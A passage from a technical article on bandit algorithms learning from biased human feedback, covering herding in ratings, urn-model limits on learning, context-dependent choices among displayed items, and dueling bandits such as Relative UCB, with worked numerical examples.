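and style A's average settles at 0.62. Solving the equation with ρ = 0.62 gives the true rate, 0.70.

Avg-UCB also uses a wider bonus:

√(β ln t / n^min(1, 2λ))

Here β sets the general level of caution, and λ is a lower limit on how sharply G curves. The value of λ is 1 without herding and 0.25 in the weighted-average example. The bonus shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n when λ is at least 0.5, but when λ is 0.25 it shrinks as 1/n^0.25, the same rate as the errors it has to cover.

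The regret limit follows from the same reasoning as for UCB1. A worse arm stops getting pulls once its bonus is no more than about half its gap. With λ = 0.25, that takes a number of pulls proportional to (ln T / gap²)², and each pull loses the gap. Regret is therefore of order

(ln T)² / gap³

compared with ln T / gap without herding. This is still sublinear, but small gaps become much more expensive: halving the gap multiplies the limit by eight instead of two. If users give a weight of 0.9 to past ratings, the limit is of order (ln T)⁵ / gap⁹. For a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, that expression is about a trillion, so unless the constant in front of it is tiny, the guarantee has no practical value.

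These limits assume that users' feedback doesn't respond too steeply to past ratings, meaning that raising ρ always raises F by less than the increase in ρ. If the response is steeper in places, G can have several low points, and chance early on determines which one the average reaches. The learner could still work out the true success rate from the average's resting point, since each average corresponds to only one success rate. But Tang and Ho have no general result for how long the average takes to settle, so they can't choose the bonus or prove a regret limit.

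The learner must also know F, the probability of positive feedback across the whole population given quality and past ratings, but it doesn't need to know how each person behaves. Tang and Ho suggest that a company could estimate F through market research or experiments that compare people's real experiences with their reports. They say that small errors in F do little harm. A large error could bring back the two-worlds problem, because the learner would convert averages into the wrong success rates.

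### Correcting each press instead of the average

Much of the slowdown happens because Avg-UCB uses only the running average, in which every early error influences later reports. In the weighted-average model, a learner that knows the weights can correct each press before averaging. It records the average ρ that the user saw and replaces the press X with

4X − 3ρ

If the user saw an average of 0.8, the correction changes "good" to 1.6 and "bad" to −2.4. If the true success rate is 0.7, the user presses "good" with probability 0.775, so the expected corrected value is 0.775 × 1.6 − 0.225 × 2.4 = 0.7. The correction gives the right expected value whatever the user saw, which is the condition UCB1's proof requires.

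The two possible corrected values are 4 apart, so the bonus must be four times its usual size, which makes the main term in the limit on pulls 16 times as large. Regret still grows as ln T / gap, so herding with a fixed and known weight slows learning much as a high error rate does.

*Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar model in which the weight on past ratings is unknown. Its algorithm, TS-Conf, is a form of Thompson sampling that estimates this weight, α, together with the user's preferences. The upper bound on its regret is proportional to 1/(1 − α), so a weight of 0.75 makes the bound four times as large. The bound also includes the regret from estimating α, and regret can still be linear if the feedback doesn't allow the learner to determine α. In experiments with data from Amazon Music, MovieLens, Yelp and Google Maps, TS-Conf did better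 than standard algorithms that ignore herding.

### When past ratings gain influence

People may reasonably trust an average of 1,000 ratings more than an average of three. In Tang and Ho's *beta-herding* model, users treat earlier reports as evidence and count their own experience as m further reports. After n reports with a positive share ρ, the probability of positive feedback is

(mμ + nρ) / (m + n)

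With m = 4, a user's own experience makes up half of their judgement after four earlier reports, 4% after 96 and 0.4% after 996. Each user behaves sensibly, but later users mostly repeat what earlier users reported.

The process works like drawing balls from an urn. For style A with m = 4, the urn starts with 2.8 "good" balls and 1.2 "bad" ones (the mathematics allows fractions). Each user draws a ball at random, reports whether it is "good" or "bad", and puts it back with another of the same kind. If the first few draws happen to be "bad", the added "bad" balls make later draws more likely to be "bad" too.

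In the average-herding model, every user pulls the average a little towards the truth, but nothing in the urn model does this. If 40% of the balls are "good", the next draw is "good" with probability 40%, so the expected share after the draw is still 40%. Each new ball also changes the share less, because it makes up a smaller part of the total. The share therefore settles at a value that depends on chance in the early draws.

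Tang and Ho prove that the final average follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters mμ and m(1 − μ). Its mean is the true success rate μ, and its standard deviation is

√(μ(1 − μ) / (m + 1))

For style A with m = 4, this is √(0.21 / 5), or about 0.2. Style A's average has an 18% chance of settling below 0.5, even with unlimited reports.

Something similar happened with real people in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 participants listen to and download 48 unknown songs. Some saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were divided at random among eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The songs' popularity differed more between these worlds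 than between groups of people who chose independently. Ranking the songs by downloads, which made other people's choices more prominent, increased the differences further.

The best songs in this experiment rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so quality still mattered. The participants also chose what to listen to and download, while Tang and Ho's users only report on what they receive. The experiment therefore supports the idea that early luck can have lasting effects, but it doesn't show that ratings follow the urn model.

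### Why no algorithm can recover the truth

Tang and Ho show that a learner can't find the true success rate even by examining the whole sequence of reports instead of just the final average. They calculate the reports' *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. Independent, accurate reports each add the same amount of information, so the total grows without limit. With beta-herding, the weight on a user's own experience is m / (m + n), and the information in a report is roughly proportional to the square of that weight. This information falls so quickly with each report that the total stays below a fixed limit.

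Once the urn's final share of "good" is known, the order of the reports adds no information about how the urn started. An endless sequence of reports therefore gives the learner exactly as much information as one random draw from the Beta distribution. For style A with m = 4, that is about as much as six accurate presses would give, and no unbiased estimate of the success rate can have a standard deviation below 0.19, however many users take part.

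Tang and Ho conclude that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this model, because some chance of confusing two arms always remains. An algorithm can still do well on some problems. For example, one that always picks style A has no regret if style A happens to be best. Knowing the feedback function helps the learner in the average-herding model but not here, because the reports don't contain enough information.

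Their paper gives police patrols as an example. If officers stop more people in areas with many past reports of crime, they will report more crime there. If their reports follow the urn model, sending more patrols can't reveal which area really has the most crime.

How much this matters in practice depends on m. The table shows what happens if styles A and B both receive unlimited reports.

| m | Standard deviation of A's final average | Chance that B's final average is higher than A's | Accurate presses that would be as informative as all of A's reports |
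|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 26% | 6 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 9% | 21 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 101 |

With m = 4, a learner that trusts the final averages has about a one in four chance of preferring style B to style A. With m = 100, the mistake is so rare that most companies would never notice it, although regret is still linear in theory. Tang and Ho prove that beta-herding can defeat any algorithm, but they don't estimate m from data, so they can't say how often this would happen on a real website.

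### Hiding past ratings from some users

The learner can avoid this result by changing what users see. Tang and Ho propose a two-stage policy. For the first T^α rounds, where α is between 0 and 1, the learner hides all past ratings and runs an ordinary UCB algorithm. It then shows all later users the arm it has used most, along with that arm's past ratings. Herding can't affect the choice of arm in this second stage because the learner no longer updates it.

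In a million rounds, α = 0.5 means hiding the ratings from 1,000 users. That would usually be enough to identify the best of the three writing styles. If each style's average rating equals its true mean, UCB1 uses style A for about 800 of the 1,000 drafts, so the assistant clearly picks the right style.

The guarantee is weaker because it also has to cover arms that are very hard to tell apart. After T^α accurate reports, the learner's uncertainty about an arm is roughly 1/T^(α/2). It may lose about that much in each of the remaining rounds, of which there are nearly T. The main term of the regret limit is therefore of order

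T^(1 − α/2) × √(ln T)

This is sublinear for any α above 0. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, it grows as T^0.75 when α = 0.5 and as T^0.6 when α = 0.8. Setting α to 0.8 means hiding ratings from about 63,000 out of a million users. The simplified rates that Tang and Ho give below the theorem don't match its formula.

Hiding ratings from everyone would reduce regret further, but a company may have good reasons to show them, and Tang and Ho wanted to change an existing website as little as possible. They call the policy a toy example. It assumes that people who see no ratings give unbiased feedback, but a user who likes compliments will still like them when the ratings are hidden. Contrast effects would also remain if the same person judged several drafts.

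### When choosing an arm makes it look better

Past choices can distort feedback even if nobody sees any ratings. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, study hiring committees whose members favour people like themselves. Each person hired joins the committee, so hiring more people from one group makes later candidates from that group look better. In their model, an arm's average feedback is its true mean multiplied by f(x), where x is the share of past pulls that went to that arm and f never falls as x rises.

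In the writing example, users might come to like the style they see most often. Suppose f(x) = x, the simplest case, and the assistant has used style A for 30% of its drafts and style B for 60%. Style A then gets an average score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while style B gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. UCB then uses style B more, which widens the difference. Faw and colleagues prove that UCB can have linear regret in this model, even with only two arms.

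The remedy is to use the arms in turn. If each of the three styles gets a third of the drafts, all their scores are multiplied by the same 1/3, so the averages of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.13 are in the right order. Faw and colleagues' algorithm works in stages. In each stage it pulls every remaining arm equally often and drops any arm whose average for that stage is clearly below the best. The learner doesn't need to know f, because equal turns keep the distortion nearly equal for all the remaining arms.

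This fairness slows learning. With three styles and f(x) = x, the gaps are a third of their true size, so separating the styles takes about nine times as many pulls. Faw and colleagues prove that a large part of this increase is unavoidable even for a learner that knows f exactly. Such a learner could divide each score by the known distortion, but this would make the scores of rarely used arms extremely noisy.

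Pulling the arms in turn wouldn't solve the beta-herding problem, because new reports in the urn model become less and less informative no matter how the learner divides its pulls. In Faw and colleagues' model, by contrast, an arm that gets a third of the pulls keeps producing informative feedback for as long as the learner uses it.

The guarantee for taking turns also requires the learner to know the total number of rounds in advance, and this number must be large enough to outweigh any initial favouritism. Restarting the algorithm for longer and longer runs usually removes the need to know the number in advance, but it doesn't work here because the users' favouritism carries over from one run to the next.

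## Does UCB still work when a judgement depends on the other options shown?

So far, the user has judged one draft at a time. Many systems show several options together, and the user's judgement of each one can then depend on the others. A plain draft may look fine beside a sloppy one but dull beside a witty one. In *UCB Provably Learns From Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2023) prove that UCB can still find the best set of options to show if that set meets one condition.

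In Yang and colleagues' setting, there are n items (the arms). In each round the learner shows k of them and sees a separate response to each, such as a click or no click. The reward for the round is the sum of the responses. An item's average response depends on the set it appears in, so it may beat another item in one set and lose to it in the next, and preferences may even form a cycle. Regret is how much less reward the learner gets than it would by showing the best set every time. Yang and colleagues count the responses as the true reward, so their result doesn't cover cases where people click on things that are bad for them.

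If a judgement could depend on the other options shown in any way, results for one set would not help predict results for another, and the learner would have to test every set. With 20 items and ten slots, there are 184,756 possible sets.

The version of UCB that Yang and colleagues study keeps one average for each item over all its appearances, regardless of which other items were shown with it. Each round, it shows the k items with the highest indices. The index is the same as UCB1's, except that the bonus uses the total number of rounds, T, instead of the number so far, so the learner must know T in advance.

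### The camera example

A shop recommends three of six items to a customer who wants a camera, and the customer accepts at most one. Customers accept Nikon 35% of the time, Canon 30%, Sony 25%, and Shoes and Keyboard 1% each, whatever else the shop shows. The sixth item, "Digital Camera", attracts customers whose favourite brand is missing. Its acceptance rate is 85% minus the combined rates of the two items shown with it.

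The best set is Nikon, Canon and Sony, with a total of 0.90 acceptances per round. Every set that contains Digital Camera totals 0.85.

| Shown with Digital Camera | Digital Camera's rate | Best rate among the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Nikon, Canon | 20% | 35% |
| Nikon, Sony | 25% | 35% |
| Canon, Sony | 30% | 30% |
| Nikon, Shoes | 49% | 35% |
| Canon, Shoes | 54% | 30% |
| Sony, Shoes | 59% | 25% |
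| Shoes, Keyboard | 83% | 1% |

Keyboard can replace Shoes in the middle three rows without changing the numbers. Digital Camera therefore has the highest rate in seven of the ten possible sets that include it, although the best set doesn't include it.

This looks like it would mislead a learner that keeps one average per item. If the shop tried all ten sets equally often, Digital Camera would average 48%, well above Nikon. The three best averages would belong to Digital Camera, Nikon and Canon. A learner that committed to those three would lose 0.05 acceptances in every later round, so its regret would grow linearly.

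UCB escapes the trap because it keeps updating its averages. Digital Camera's rate is only 20% when it is shown beside Nikon and Canon. If it starts with 100 appearances and an average of 48%, then, ignoring the bonuses, its average falls to Sony's 25% after about 460 more rounds, and Sony can replace it. UCB still needs the bonus to protect Sony from early bad luck. In Yang and colleagues' simulation of this example, the items' indices first fell together, then Nikon's and Canon's separated from the rest. After that, the learner showed both in every round.

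### The condition

Yang and colleagues call their condition *weak optimal set consistency*. Write Q_s(a) for the average response to item a in set s, and s\* for the best set. For every other set s and every item a that belongs to both,

Q_s(a) ≥ Q_s\*(a)

The condition requires each item in the best set to do at least as well in any other set as it does in the best set. The idea is that the best set contains the strongest competition. The camera example meets the condition because the three brands have the same rates in every set. The condition doesn't restrict items outside the best set, so Digital Camera's rate can range from 20% to 83%.

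Several standard models meet the condition too. One is the multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets. If item i has value vᵢ, the chance that a customer picks it is

e^(vᵢ) / (1 + the sum of e^(vⱼ) over all items shown)

where the 1 stands for picking nothing. The best set consists of the items with the highest values, so it has the largest denominator, and each of its items has its lowest chance there.

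### Why optimism survives

The regret proof for UCB1 relies on the best arm's index staying above its true mean. When a judgement depends on the other options shown, an item has no single mean, so the proof instead uses the item's average when it is shown in the best set.

Nikon's rate in the best set is 35%. Its overall average mixes results from many sets, but under the condition its expected rate in each set is at least 35%, so the expected value of the average is too. The bonus offsets an observed average that is low by chance. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, every item in the best set keeps an index at or above its best-set rate for the whole run.

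As with UCB1, an overrated item keeps appearing until new responses bring its index down, so most indices fall together and stay close to a common level. Once that level drops below 35%, Nikon is in every set, because its own index can't fall that far. Canon is also in every set once the level drops below 30%.

We still need to show that the level can't stay high for long. Suppose Nikon and Canon are already permanent, and the third place still rotates among items with indices of at least 25%. The indices of the three items shown add up to at least 0.90, but a wrong set averages at most 0.85 acceptances per round. After W wrong rounds, the indices exceed the acceptances by a total of at least 0.05 × W, and only the bonuses can account for this excess. Their total contribution grows as √W, so W can't keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof has to make this comparison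 over the whole run, because an item's average still includes its old successes from when it was shown with weaker items.

### How strong the guarantee is

Let ε be the difference in average total reward between the best set and the second-best. Yang and colleagues prove that regret is at most of the order of the smaller of

k³ × n × ln T / ε and k² × √(n × T × ln T)

They also prove that any algorithm that does well on every such problem must have regret of at least the order of n × ln T / ε on some of them. The first upper bound matches this lower bound except for a factor that depends on k, the number of slots. That factor is 27 for three slots and 1,000 for ten.

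Nobody seems to have closed this gap. An earlier version of the work, *Combinatorial Bandits without Total Order for Arms* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2021), gave an upper bound with k² where the 2023 paper has k³. It also suggested that the true lower bound may be higher, because the hard problems in its proof used items with a consistent order. *PRISM* (Yang, Chen and Sanghavi), a later paper on the same question, states the same two bounds as the 2023 paper.

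The proof's constants are also large. In the camera example, they give a limit of about 3.1 million lost acceptances in a million rounds, while a shop that showed Digital Camera, Nikon and Canon every time would lose only 50,000. The limit is lower than that shop's loss only after tens of millions of rounds. For shorter runs, the theorem therefore shows why UCB recovers but doesn't give a useful estimate of how fast.

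### Items that need each other

The condition fails when items are complements, so that each makes the other more attractive. Suppose a shop has two display slots and four items. A printer and its ink cartridge each get a click 60% of the time when they appear together and 10% when they appear apart. A lamp and a mug each get a click 30% of the time, whatever appears beside them.

| Pair | Total clicks per round |
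|---|---|
| Printer and cartridge | 1.2 |
| Lamp and mug | 0.6 |
| Any other pair | 0.4 |

The printer does much worse outside the best set than in it, the opposite of what the condition requires. If the shop paired items at random, the printer would appear with the cartridge a third of the time and average about 27%, below the lamp's average.

If clicks matched these rates exactly, the printer and the cartridge would soon have identical records, and UCB would show them together and discover how good they are. But clicks are random, so one of the two can get ahead of the other, and then they appear apart. In a run of a million rounds, where ln T is 13.8, about 690 appearances without the cartridge bring the printer's index down to

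0.10 + √(2 × 13.8 / 690) = 0.30

The lamp and the mug almost certainly keep indices above 0.30, so the printer never appears again. Without the printer, the cartridge gets clicks only 10% of the time, and it drops out as well. UCB then shows the lamp and the mug for the rest of the run and loses 0.6 clicks per round. If the printer and the cartridge happen to appear together often enough at the start, UCB finds the best pair instead.

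Optimism doesn't help here because the printer's index can fall far below 0.60, its rate in the best set. UCB corrects overrating, as with Digital Camera, but the printer is underrated, so the learner stops showing it.

With so few items, an easy remedy is to treat each pair as a single arm. The shop then has six arms with fixed averages, and ordinary UCB1 works without any condition once the totals are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The camera shop would have 20 arms. With 20 items and ten slots, there are too many sets for this to be practical.

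### Near-copies and decoys

Close substitutes can break the condition too. *DeepHalo* (2026), a paper on modelling such choices, describes the *similarity effect*, in which an option loses appeal when shown with one that resembles it. Suppose a film service has two slots, and each viewer picks at most one film. One thriller gets 50% of viewers when shown with a comedy, and a near-copy of that thriller gets 45%. The comedy gets 30% with either one. When the two thrillers are shown together, they split their audience and get 25% each.

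The best set is the first thriller and the comedy, with a total of 0.80. But the first thriller does worse beside its near-copy than in the best set, so the condition fails. If early luck puts the near-copy ahead, the first thriller competes with the comedy for the remaining slot and gets only 25%, against the comedy's 30%. UCB can then settle on the near-copy and the comedy, for a total of 0.75, and lose 0.05 every round from then on. This may be a more common problem than complements, since in many products the best set is varied, and varied items compete less with each other.

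Decoys are another well-documented exception. In the *attraction effect*, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one of the existing options makes that option more popular. *On the estimation of discrete choice models to capture irrational customer behaviors* (2021) reports an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which adding a third option raised the second option's share from 50% to 57%. The effect also seems to occur outside laboratories. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found that wine purchases in the UK leaned towards wines that were both better and cheaper than others in the choice set. Frequent wine buyers showed much less of this bias.

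A decoy in the best set can break the condition because the item it helps does worse without it. A decoy outside the best set can also break it, by drawing customers away from a rival in that set. The condition is sufficient for the guarantee, but UCB may still do well when the condition doesn't hold.

### Sharing information between items

The guarantee is for a version of UCB that learns about each item separately, which is slow with thousands of items. Systems with that many items usually predict responses from features, as linear UCB does. In *Contextual Set Selection Under Human Feedback With Model Misspecification*, Yang, Sen and Sanghavi (2023) study one such method, C²UCB, which also chooses k items at a time. They allow each item's average response to differ from the linear model's prediction by a small amount that may depend on the other items shown.

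For any error size above zero, however small, the paper constructs a problem in which C²UCB's regret is k × T / 2, or half a click per slot in every round. The paper's own algorithm adds an allowance for the error to each item's index. Its regret can still grow linearly, but at a rate proportional to the size of the error, so small errors do little harm.

However, a badly wrong model can still lead to good choices. In *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, Banerjee and Gopalan identify conditions under which linear UCB has sublinear regret even when its predictions are far from the truth.

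### Simulations and real choices

Yang and colleagues proved their result for a model of inconsistency and tested it only on simulated customers. In all four kinds of simulation, UCB had lower regret than two algorithms designed for consistent preferences. In one simulation, the best two of ten items had rates of 47% and 45% when shown together, while a third item reached 67.5% whenever it was shown without either of them. One of the other algorithms permanently discarded one of the best two items and had linear regret, but UCB did not.

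All four simulations met the condition, so they provide no evidence about what happens when the condition fails. Each result is also an average of only five runs, which is few for an algorithm that occasionally has a run with very high regret.

No published trial seems to have run this algorithm on real people's choices or checked whether those choices meet the condition. *The Revenue Cost of Inference in Online Assortment Optimization* (2025), one of the nearest studies, describes a week-long experiment at Alibaba with more than 10 million customer visits. A rule that chose products using a multinomial logit model earned 5.17 yuan per visit, compared with 4.04 for the company's existing method. That is a good result for a model in which products compete with each other, but the model assumes consistent preferences, and the experiment didn't involve UCB.

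*Dynamic Slate Recommendation with Gated Recurrent Units and Thompson Sampling* (2021) tested recommendations on live users and compared a model that accounted for the set of options each user had seen with one that didn't. The model without this information did better in both controlled online experiments, but the model with it did better during a period when the sets shown were less informative.

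A company could look for violations by replacing one item at a time in the best set it has found. If the remaining items then get fewer clicks, and the set is in fact the best one, the condition fails. But a shop that had settled on the lamp and the mug would find no violation, because each is clicked 30% of the time whatever is shown beside it. The shop would have to replace the lamp and the mug at the same time to discover the printer and the cartridge.

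## How does UCB work when the trainer compares two options?

A trainer who only says which of two options is better gives neither option a score, so UCB can't calculate an average score for either one. It can instead record how often each option beats each of the others and add its confidence bonus to those win rates.

### Duels and their regret

In a *dueling bandit* problem, the learner shows two arms in each round and learns only which one the trainer prefers. The trainer prefers arm i to arm j with a fixed probability p(i, j), called the win rate of i over j.

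Suppose the writing assistant now shows two drafts in different styles. The user picks the one that satisfies them, or picks at random if both do or neither does. The better style then wins with a probability of one half plus half the gap between the two styles' satisfaction rates. Style A therefore beats B 60% of the time and C 65%, and B beats C 55%.

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, define regret by how easily the best arm would beat the two arms shown. If arm 1 is the best, a duel between arms i and j costs

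[(p(1, i) − ½) + (p(1, j) − ½)] / 2

A duel between A and B has a regret of 0.05, and one between B and C has a regret of 0.125. Only a duel between A and itself has zero regret. As Ailon, Karnin and Joachims point out in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014), such a duel also gives the learner no information, and a real product would just show one option. A dueling learner has to stop exploring to reach zero regret, whereas an ordinary bandit learner keeps learning about its best arm while using it.

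Ailon and colleagues instead measure regret in true reward, as the gap between the best arm and the average of the two arms chosen, which doubles every figure in this example. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) also defines a *weak* regret, which counts only the better of the two arms. That may suit an assistant whose user sends the better draft and deletes the other, because a duel between A and B then adds no regret.

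### Relative UCB, step by step

Zoghi and colleagues' algorithm, Relative UCB (RUCB), keeps a table of how often each arm has beaten each other arm. In each round it does the following:

1. For every pair, it calculates an optimistic win rate for i against j, which is i's share of their duels so far plus √(α ln t / n). Here n is the number of duels between the two, and α sets the level of caution. Pairs with no duels get a high default value, and an arm's win rate against itself is ½.
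2. It looks for arms whose optimistic win rate is at least ½ against every other arm. Any of these might be the best, and RUCB picks one of them at random as the *champion*. If there are none, it picks any arm at random.
3. It chooses as *challenger* the arm with the highest optimistic win rate against the champion.
4. It shows the two arms and records the winner.

With α = 2, the bonus equals UCB1's. Zoghi and colleagues used α = 0.51 in their experiments, which makes the bonus about half as large.

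Suppose the assistant has run 500 duels with α = 0.51. Style A has won 183 of 300 against B and 96 of 150 against C, and B has won 26 of 50 against C. The table gives each style's optimistic win rate.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Style B can't be champion, because even its optimistic win rate against A is below ½. Styles A and C both qualify. If RUCB picks A, the first column gives C as the challenger, and if it picks C, the last column gives A, so the next duel is between A and C, the only pair that can still change the answer.

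If C loses this duel and the next one, its optimistic win rate against A falls just below ½. Style A is then the only possible champion, and the highest value in its column is its own ½, so the assistant shows only style A. The bonuses keep growing slowly with t, so about a dozen rounds later C qualifies again and gets another duel.

The regret proof resembles the one for UCB1. For A and B to meet, B's optimistic win rate against A must be at least 0.50, although its true win rate is 0.40. If the confidence bounds hold, the observed rate is at most 0.40 plus the bonus, so the bonus must be at least 0.05. This limits the number of duels between A and B to

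4α ln t / 0.10²

With α = 2, that is about 7,370 duels in 10,000 rounds. This is four times the main term of UCB1's limit on pulls of style B, because the gap in win rates is half the gap in success rates.

The limit on total regret grows as ln t, but it sums terms for all pairs of arms, and 64 arms form 2,016 pairs. It also holds only after a starting period whose length depends heavily on α. For three arms and 99% confidence, the theorem's formula gives a starting period of 13 rounds when α is 2 and more than 10²³³ rounds when α is 0.51, the setting in the experiments, which therefore has no useful guarantee. With α = 2, however, all three styles would still be possible champions after the 500 duels above.

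The experiments tested 64 methods of ranking search results, and simulated users' clicks decided each duel. RUCB had a fifth to a tenth of the regret of the best earlier algorithm in the comparison and reached higher accuracy in about a fifth of the time. Later algorithms improved on RUCB in theory. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues proved a counterpart of the Lai–Robbins limit for duels in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015), and their algorithm reaches it in very long runs.

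### What "best" means when preferences run in circles

RUCB assumes that one arm, called the *Condorcet winner*, beats every other arm more than half the time, but there may not be one. Suppose three users rank the styles A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each user is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model can't produce such a cycle, because it gives every option a single value.

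Two common alternatives are the *Copeland winner*, the arm that beats the most other arms, and the *Borda winner*, the arm with the highest average win rate against the others. The table shows two sets of preferences for which the definitions give different results.

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Condorcet | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow favourite | 55% | 95% | 55% | A | A | B |
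| Circle | 60% | 90% | 40% | None | A, B and C tie | B |

In the first row, A wins every match narrowly, for an average of 55%. B loses narrowly to A but beats C by a wide margin, for an average of 70%. Zoghi and colleagues prefer the Condorcet winner here because users who could choose between A and B would choose A, so B's results against C don't matter. They add that finding the Borda winner needs no special algorithm. An ordinary bandit learner can find it by treating "show arm i against a random opponent" as a pull of arm i and a win as a reward of 1.

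In the second row, RUCB never settles on one style. After enough duels, every style has an optimistic win rate below ½ against the style that beats it, so no style qualifies as champion. RUCB then keeps picking a style at random and finding the one that beats it.

How often a Condorcet winner exists depends on the data. In the 2013 experiments, random subsets of the 64 ranking methods had one more than 97% of the time at every subset size, although the methods below the winner often beat one another in circles. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) found that in other realistic search problems, the chance of a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the number of arms grew.

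Their algorithm for such cases, Copeland Confidence Bound, keeps both an upper and a lower bound on every win rate. It picks an arm that might still have the most wins, then an opponent that could show it doesn't. An algorithm designed for Condorcet winners can't simply be used here instead. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) describes how Komiyama and colleagues' method may use its duels to prove that each of several arms loses to something, which rules them out as Condorcet winners but doesn't identify the Copeland winner.

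With three arms and no ties, the Copeland rule adds nothing, since there is either a Condorcet winner or a three-way draw. Adding a duplicate can also change the winner. If the developers add an exact copy of style C to the circle, B beats two styles while every other style beats one, so B becomes the only Copeland winner even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Partly for this reason, *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) argues for the *von Neumann winner*, a random mixture of arms that wins at least half its duels against every arm. For the circle in the table, the mixture uses A two-thirds of the time and B and C one-sixth each, whereas the Borda rule would always use B. The designer has to choose between the rules based on what the system is for, because the choice can't be made from the data alone.

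### Two ordinary learners against each other

Ailon and colleagues also proposed Sparring, which needs no table of pairs. One ordinary bandit learner chooses the left draft and another chooses the right one. The learner whose draft wins gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. In simulations with six arms, Sparring had the lowest regret of five algorithms in all 16 settings, but RUCB was not among the five.

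Ailon and colleagues could not prove that Sparring works, because each learner's rewards depend on what the other one does. Suppose the right-hand learner starts by showing mostly style C. If the left-hand learner tries style B then, B wins 55% of its duels. Later the right-hand learner settles on style A, and the left-hand learner's style A wins only 50% of its duels. B's old average is then higher than A's new one. This breaks UCB1's assumption that each arm has a fixed mean, and Ailon and colleagues warned that both learners might get stuck on a bad arm.

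Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, proved that the expected regret of the duels is exactly the average of the two learners' own regrets, so two good learners make a good dueling algorithm. But the learners must perform well even when rewards shift in response to their choices, which rules out UCB1 and other methods designed for fixed average rewards. Saha and Gaillard used a randomized learner that handles both fixed and shifting rewards. With it, they obtained the first regret limit for Condorcet winners that has the best possible dependence on both the number of arms and the gaps. Earlier limits for runs of finite length contained much larger terms when the gaps were small or there were many arms.

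UCB can still play this role if each learner always compares options against the same opponent. Another of Ailon and colleagues' methods, MultiSBM, runs a separate UCB learner for each possible left-hand arm. The learner for style C, for example, only receives results from comparisons against style C. The right-hand arm in one round becomes the left-hand arm in the next, so a good choice by one learner gives the next one a good opponent. Ailon and colleagues proved that in long runs the regret is comparable to that of UCB with direct rewards. The proof assumes that win rates rise in a straight line with the difference in value, as they do for the three styles here.

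### Why lopsided comparisons teach little

Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates follow an S-shaped curve that flattens out as the difference in value grows.

| Difference in value | Chance that the better option wins | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

The slope measures how much the win rate changes when the difference in value changes slightly. Where the slope is small, very different values predict almost the same results.

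For example, suppose two good drafts are worth 4 and 5 and a terrible one is worth 0. The good drafts beat the terrible one 98.2% and 99.3% of the time. Telling these rates apart takes about 1,500 comparisons if we want the observed difference to be twice its standard error. Comparing the two good drafts directly takes about 15.

Finding that A nearly always beats a terrible draft gives little evidence of how A would do against B. This has little effect on RUCB, which only has to determine which option wins each duel, and a lopsided duel settles that quickly. It is a problem for learners that estimate values from features, as linear UCB does, because they use each comparison to predict the results of others.

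Earlier regret bounds for such learners include a factor κ, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope any pair of arms can have. If values range from −5 to 5, the largest difference is 10 and κ is about 22,000. For a linear model with d features, several of these bounds grow as κ × d × √T, so they are about 22,000 times as large as they would be with κ = 1.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove κ from the main term. Their algorithm, GINOP, keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well. In each round it chooses the pair of arms that maximizes

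estimated value of x + estimated value of x′ + ω(x, x′)

where ω is the largest disagreement among the remaining functions about the difference in value between x and x′. The first two terms favour good arms, and the last favours pairs whose difference is still uncertain. An arm has no uncertain difference from itself, so GINOP avoids showing the same arm twice until it has learned enough.

As GINOP improves, it increasingly compares good arms with other good arms, where the slope is close to 0.25. Ben Yahmed and colleagues therefore get a limit for linear models that, apart from logarithmic factors, is of order

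2d√T + κd³

The first term grows at the same rate as the limit for learning from direct rewards, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. In this sense, comparisons are as statistically efficient as direct rewards, though one comparison doesn't necessarily give as much information as one score. The result assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward function is among those the learner considers.

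The second term doesn't grow with T, but it can be very large. With ten features and values from −5 to 5, and ignoring constants, the first term overtakes it only after about a trillion rounds. With values from −1 to 1, this happens after about 230,000 rounds. The algorithm's regret may be far below its limit, as UCB1's is. In simulations of 2,000 rounds with 30 arms, GINOP generally had lower regret than earlier methods, although one method that also avoids κ did about as well.

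Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result by a different method in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. Their algorithm pairs the arm that currently looks best with an optimistically chosen opponent. They prove that the number of rounds with large errors grows only logarithmically with T, though it may depend exponentially on the range of values. In both papers, lopsided comparisons therefore do serious harm mostly in the early rounds.

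### Are comparisons better than scores?

Researchers often justify comparisons by saying they are easier for people and more reliable than scores. Saha and Gaillard, for instance, write that relative feedback is often easier, faster and cheaper to collect.

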